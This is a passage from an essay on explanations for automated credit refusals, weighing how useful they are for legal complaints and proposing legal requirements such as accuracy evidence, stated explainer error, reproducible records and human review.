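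It is harder to use an explanation to check for unlawful criteria. If a letter names the applicant's sex as a reason, the applicant has strong grounds for a complaint, even if the explainer got the size of the effect wrong. But a letter that doesn't mention sex is very weak evidence that sex played no part, since the model may use it indirectly or the lender may have chosen a different explanation. Regulators should therefore be willing to investigate when an explanation looks suspicious, but they shouldn't decide against investigating just because it looks harmless.

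Mansi and colleagues suggest a simple way to make explanations more useful for complaints. They distinguish information about the law, such as a person's rights, from information someone could use in a legal dispute, such as a doctor's notes. Most explainers provide neither. The lender's letter would provide both if it included a sentence on how to request a review and a copy of the record.

### What the law could require as well

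Metikoš hopes courts will read Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring interpretable models and as much access as possible for critical outsiders. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, similarly argues that the right to an explanation should oblige courts to prepare for challenges while still developing a system. Smaller additions to the law could each fix a specific weakness in the letters.

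**Evidence that the model is accurate** would help an applicant most when a prediction is wrong. A German bill from 2024, which had not become law when Langenbucher wrote, would require credit agencies to use a statistical procedure that is demonstrably relevant to predicting the behaviour in question. This is a useful minimum, but a procedure that meets it can still be wrong about a particular group. The applicant needs more specific evidence, such as the share of similar past borrowers who repaid.

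Once the lender's model refuses everyone with a low income and a missed payment, the lender stops learning whether such people repay, so it may no longer be able to estimate their repayment rate. It could approve some of them at random to find out. If the true rate is 70%, the lender would need about 340 such loans to estimate it with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, just enough to distinguish it from the 65% threshold. If the model was right and only half repay, about 170 of those loans would default. Small lenders would probably have to pool their data.

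**Stating the explainer's error** would answer the criticism by Fresz and colleagues, but the law would have to specify what to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that researchers use many measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, which is a problem unless there is a way to choose between them. For a refusal letter, the most suitable measure is probably relevance error, the chance that someone to whom the stated reasons also apply gets a different decision.

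An average could still hide an error in the case that matters, as it did with the global surrogate. A better rule for advice would be to run the real model on the suggested change before sending the letter. This takes one run and would have caught the mistake about the credit card.

**A record of the settings** would let an authority reproduce the letter. The lender would have to keep the version of the model, the explainer, the reference profile, the number of samples and the random seed. An examiner could then see, for example, that the lender had compared low-income applicants only with one another, which keeps income out of every letter. The lender would have to defend that choice, though the record wouldn't prove it unreasonable. The record would be of little use if the lender deleted the old model after refitting it.

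**Human review with the power to reverse the decision** already exists in the Consumer Credit Directive and several other laws. How much it helps depends on the reviewer. If 100 applicants asked for a review of a wrong refusal, a reviewer like the trusting loan officer in the earlier example would reverse 10 of the refusals, and one like the discerning officer would reverse 90. The law could require lenders to test their reviewers with cases whose correct outcome is known, and to publish the results. Reviewers would also need the repayment figures, because they can't tell from the score and the reasons for it that the score is wrong.
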